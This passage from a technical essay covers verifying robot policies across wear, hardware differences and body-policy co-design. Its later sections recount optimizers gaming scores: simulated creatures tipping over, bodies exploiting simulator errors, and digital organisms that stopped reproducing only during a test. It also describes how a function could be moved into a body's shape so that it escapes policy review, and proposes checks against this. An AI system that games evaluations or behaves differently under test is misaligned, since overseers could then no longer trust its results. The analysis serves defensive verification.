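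The record should include the test software too. Hwang, Seo and Won (2026), in *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, ran the same OpenVLA weights on the same group of simulated tasks with different evaluation settings. The success rate was 68 percent when they reset the random seed before every run and 88 percent when they matched the original seeding and simulator version. Someone who compared the 68 percent with the published 84.7 percent might have attributed the difference to the robot.

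### How quickly soft bodies change

Wear and lasting deformation can change how a soft robot moves well before anything breaks, as *Soft yet Effective Robots via Holistic Co-Design* (2025) notes. How quickly this happens varies widely. In *Multi-Mode Pneumatic Artificial Muscles Driven by Hybrid Positive-Negative Pressure* (2026), an air-driven muscle carrying 1 kg behaved consistently for about 1,000 cycles, but by cycle 5,000 it contracted 10.9 percent less than at first because repeated inflation had torn the edges of its air channels. At the test's rate of one cycle every five seconds, 5,000 cycles takes about seven hours. A bending actuator in *Flexible Electromagnetic Actuator with Liquid Metal* lost less than 5 percent of its range in 2,000 cycles.

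Parts made to the same design also differ. *Magnetic Tactile-Driven Soft Actuator for Intelligent Grasping and Firmness Evaluation* (2025) reports that three silicone actuators failed after 531, 409 and 383 cycles. Their built-in sensors did not drift beforehand, so a monitor looking for drift would have given no warning. Replacing the part after 383 cycles would not reliably prevent failures either, because a fourth actuator from the same process has a one in four chance of failing sooner than all of the first three.

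Other wear does show warning signs. *A Hybrid Hinge-Beam Continuum Robot with Passive Safety Capping* (2025) describes a flexible arm that researchers bent more than 9,000 times. The torque needed to hold it at its limit position fell along with its stiffness, gradually from 1.4 to 0.9 N·m and then rapidly. A robot could repeat this measurement every morning, and the result would not depend on its policy.

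How a soft part was recently used can matter as much as its age. *3D Printed Meter‐Scale Soft Origami Robots Capable of Load‐Bearing Actuation* reports that the resting angle of a folding actuator grew with the time it was held under pressure, for up to a day. Three hours of rest partly restored the angle, and ten minutes of reversed pressure restored it fully. A test after a weekend's rest could therefore give a better result than the same test at the end of a shift.

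The effect of repeated use also depends on what the controller holds constant. *An Origami-Based Soft Robotic Actuator for Upper Gastrointestinal Endoscopic Applications* compares two ways of driving the same type of actuator for 50 cycles. With a fixed volume of air, the actuator's maximum bend fell by 12.5 percent, which the researchers attribute to heat losses or escaping air. With a fixed pressure, they found no significant drop. A policy update that switched from one to the other would change which kind of wear matters.

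A policy can also speed up the wear. *A Robotic Testing Platform for Pipelined Discovery of Resilient Soft Actuators* (2026) found that the lifetime of rubbery, electrically driven muscles drops sharply at stronger electric fields. So it seems a retrained policy could wear out the body much sooner by commanding the top of the permitted range more often, even if no command exceeds that range. The body's contract would then need to limit accumulated load as well as each command.

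Small hardware errors can ruin a learned policy's performance. In *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) added constant errors to the joints of real two-armed robots to imitate wear and poor calibration. Average success on four precise tasks fell from 88.8 percent to 7.5 percent when the joints moved to slightly wrong positions. It fell to 5.0 percent when the joint sensors were also wrong by the same amount. In the second case, the joint readings look normal, and only the cameras can reveal the error. The researchers chose these errors, so the figures do not show how often real wear is this severe.

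Zhang and colleagues then trained the policy to adjust itself using recordings of its own failed attempts. With up to six attempts per task, it recovered 80 to 84 percent of the lost performance. This complicates verification because the commands depend on those recordings as well as on the weights. Two robots with identical weights could respond differently to the same scene, so the policy's contract would have to cover every adjustment a robot might make.

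### The same policy on another robot

Even two robots of the same model can differ so much that test results from one don't hold for the other. In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to lift a box from the floor onto a desk with a Franka Research 3 arm. It succeeded in 98 percent of runs on the arm that supplied the training data, but in only 18 percent on another arm of the same model. When they replayed the same recorded commands on both arms, the hand strayed from its original path by 6.3 mm on the first and 32.6 mm on the second. They attribute the difference to wear, manufacturing differences and details of the setup such as cable tension.

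Larger changes usually do similar damage. *One Policy, Many Embodiments* (2026) reports that success in simulation fell from about 89 to 35 percent when one robot replaced another and the scenes and cameras stayed the same. *LAP* (2026) describes such failures on real robots. OpenVLA and two other policies made no meaningful movements on any robot, while another policy often overshot when pulling out a tissue and grabbed the box. Both count as failures in a success rate, but a robot that overshoots near a person is more dangerous than one that barely moves.

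Hwang and colleagues separated two reasons for these failures. In simulation, they gave four VLAs with wrist cameras a new gripper, then changed only its appearance or only its physical properties. The figures are successes out of 100 runs.

| Policy | Original gripper | New gripper | New appearance only | New physics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 89 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| π0.5 | 82 | 1 | 2 | 35 |
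| GR00T N1.7 | 94 | 16 | 72 | 29 |
| τ0-VLA | 97 | 13 | 49 | 9 |

The first two policies lost more performance from the new appearance, and the last two from the new physics. *Cloak* (2026) concludes from tests with three unfamiliar robot hands that closing the visual gap is the key to transfer. Hwang and colleagues' results suggest that whether the visual gap matters most depends on the policy.

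They also measured how much each change altered the image features inside the network. The new physics shifted these features by 0.002 and cut GR00T's success rate by more than two-thirds, while a new arm shifted them by 0.004 but made little difference to the success rate. Someone who monitored only these features would have judged the new arm to be the more harmful change.

A fault can also go unnoticed until someone rearranges the robot's body. Bray and Cheng (2026), in *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?*, studied simulated robots built from wheeled modules that can join and separate. One wheel received only half its voltage. With six modules joined, the healthy wheels pulled the weak one along, and the robot achieved 99.6 percent of the commanded diagonal motion. The faulty module alone achieved 87.1 percent.

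Bray and Cheng distinguish what engineers observe in a test drive from what they only extrapolate from it. In one example, the drive covered speeds up to 67 percent of a wheel's no-load maximum, but the next configuration needed 86 percent. A straight line fitted to the data put the wheel's limit at 92 percent, but the real limit was 77 percent. Whenever someone carries evidence over to a new body, an assessor can likewise ask whether a test reached the speeds and loads that the new body needs.

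### Evidence that each body can renew

Some methods carry over better because they measure the new body or use fewer facts about the old one. Hwang and colleagues had the robot make six short test movements and compared the result with the original robot's response. If M₀ describes how the original robot moves when it receives a command and M describes the new one, the corrected command is

corrected command = M⁻¹ × M₀ × original command

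Turning the base of the simulated robot by 15 degrees cut π0.5's successes from 108 to 25 in 120 runs. The correction raised them to 110. Lee and colleagues use a similar idea. Their policy predicts how the hand should move, and a small linear model, fitted to each arm in less than a minute, converts the prediction into commands. With this method, the success rate on the second Franka arm was 84 percent.

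*Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) gives the policy only the positions of objects relative to the hand, with no joint readings. The policy succeeded in 80.2 percent of simulated runs on five other arms, compared with at most 33.0 percent for earlier transfer methods and almost none for general VLAs. Training on many bodies can also help a policy transfer. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), a policy trained on 817 simulated bodies walked on a real four-legged robot and a real humanoid without further training.

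These results concern success at the task, but two other systems renew the safety evidence itself. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) checks a robot arm's commands against a region of joint positions that it recalculates from the arm's geometry. If its statistical test passes, there is 99.5 percent confidence that collisions make up at most 2 percent of that region. For a sequence of ten commands, the confidence that this is true every time falls to 95 percent. The method works with different arms and policies, but it assumes that obstacles hardly move, so it does not cover a person reaching in.

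In *Effortless creation of safe robots from modules through self-programming and self-verification*, Althoff, Giusti and colleagues built real robot arms from modules that store their own mass and dimensions. After assembly, the robot combines these data into a model of its whole body. Before each movement, it checks that it could stop before anyone nearby could touch it, however that person might move. If the check fails or takes too long, the robot carries out the last stopping maneuver it verified. Nobody has to redo the safety proof by hand each time the modules are rearranged, but the stored data still have to be correct.

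### When the search includes the body

Engineers can also let a program change the body and the policy at once to maximize a score, such as distance walked. The program selects solutions by score alone, whether they lie in the policy's weights or the body's shape.

Karl Sims encountered this in 1994 with simulated creatures made of blocks, whose bodies and controllers evolved together. Their score was average speed over the ground during ten seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the creatures at first became tall and rigid and fell over instead of learning to walk, and some added a somersault. Falling works well by this measure. If a uniform 10 m tower topples without its foot slipping, its center of mass moves 5 m sideways, which averages 0.5 m per second over ten seconds. The tower needs no policy to do this, and its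 average speed is slightly higher than that of McGeer's walker.

Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping. Scoring creatures by the height of their center of gravity occasionally produced tall towers that did not move. Krcah then scored them by how high their initially lowest block rose above the ground. Some creatures improved nearly tenfold, but they were long poles with heavy blocks on top, and they scored well by tipping over headfirst and swinging their feet into the air.

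Bodies can also exploit errors in the simulator. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took larger time steps when a body had fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies with very few cells, the lowest of which sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed these cells out again with energy that had no physical source, and the robots vibrated across the floor.

David Ha's *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018) reports a similar result with a different kind of optimizer, which adjusted the leg dimensions of simulated walkers while training the policy. Without limits on the design, the optimizer produced a very tall two-legged walker that fell over and landed near the finish.

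Optimized bodies can also do what their designers want. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, evolved simulated bodies and had each one learn to move from scratch. Later generations learned faster, although selection did not directly reward fast learning, and bodies that evolved in more complex surroundings were better at learning new tasks. The researchers linked this to greater stability and energy efficiency. Powers also optimized sensor positions and controllers together for the robot that steers toward a light. As the search progressed, the sensor readings from different starting arrangements became more alike, which made the arrangements nearly the same problem for a single controller.

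Automated design is moving into hardware, though with narrower searches than in these simulations. The 2026 work on electrically driven muscles used a testing robot to help design them, and the resulting muscles powered a four-legged walker. Althoff and colleagues' system also chooses which modules to combine for a task, to save time and energy. Its search is easier to check because every candidate is built from parts with known properties.

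### Finding a function that has moved into the shape

The unintended solutions above, all from simulation, show that an optimizer can satisfy a score through the body. The same thing could plausibly happen when engineers restrict a policy to make it safer or easier to inspect, but this is an inference.

The balancing robot shows how. Suppose the score rewards staying upright and subtracts points for motor torque. A spring in the ankle adds stiffness without using the motor, so the optimizer can add a spring of 20 N·m per radian and reduce K from 60 to 40. The table gives the margin that keeps the 10 kg robot upright, for each combination of policy and body:

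| | Original ankle | Ankle with spring |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, K = 60 | 11 | 31 |
| New policy, K = 40 | −9 | 11 |

An ordinary balance test would not distinguish the original robot from the optimized one, because both have the same margin. Judged by the policy weight K alone, the optimized robot would seem to fall. With a spring of 60, the optimizer could even set K to zero, which would leave nothing in the policy to inspect.

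The same shift could hide a danger. If reviewers limit the motor speed a policy may command, an optimizer that selects for speed could add a joint spring that swings the arm faster than its motor can.

One way to find such a function is to swap policies and bodies, as in the table. A simpler way is to run the new body with its motors off. Sims's tall creatures would still have scored well, which would have shown that the policy was not responsible for the score. Sims solved this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

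Simulator errors require other checks. A tester can add the motors' work to the energy stored at the start and compare the total with the energy of the movement. Cheney's vibrating robots would fail this check. Repeating the run with smaller time steps, or in a second simulator, should expose the same problem. Someone should also watch the movement, because Krcah's scores looked like a breakthrough until the researchers saw the creatures tip over.

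The test conditions should vary as well. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria's digital organisms stopped reproducing whenever they received the fixed inputs of a test designed to remove fast reproducers. If the drop test or push is always the same, an optimizer may likewise find a body that does well in that test and little else.

Contracts help here only if engineers write them before the search starts. If the optimizer can change the body's limits and the policy's commands together, each new design can satisfy assumptions that nobody has reviewed. Fixing the maximum height, mass, reach and stored energy in advance rules out the tallest designs and the strongest springs. Someone still has to weigh and measure the finished robot, because its springs and joints may differ from the design file.
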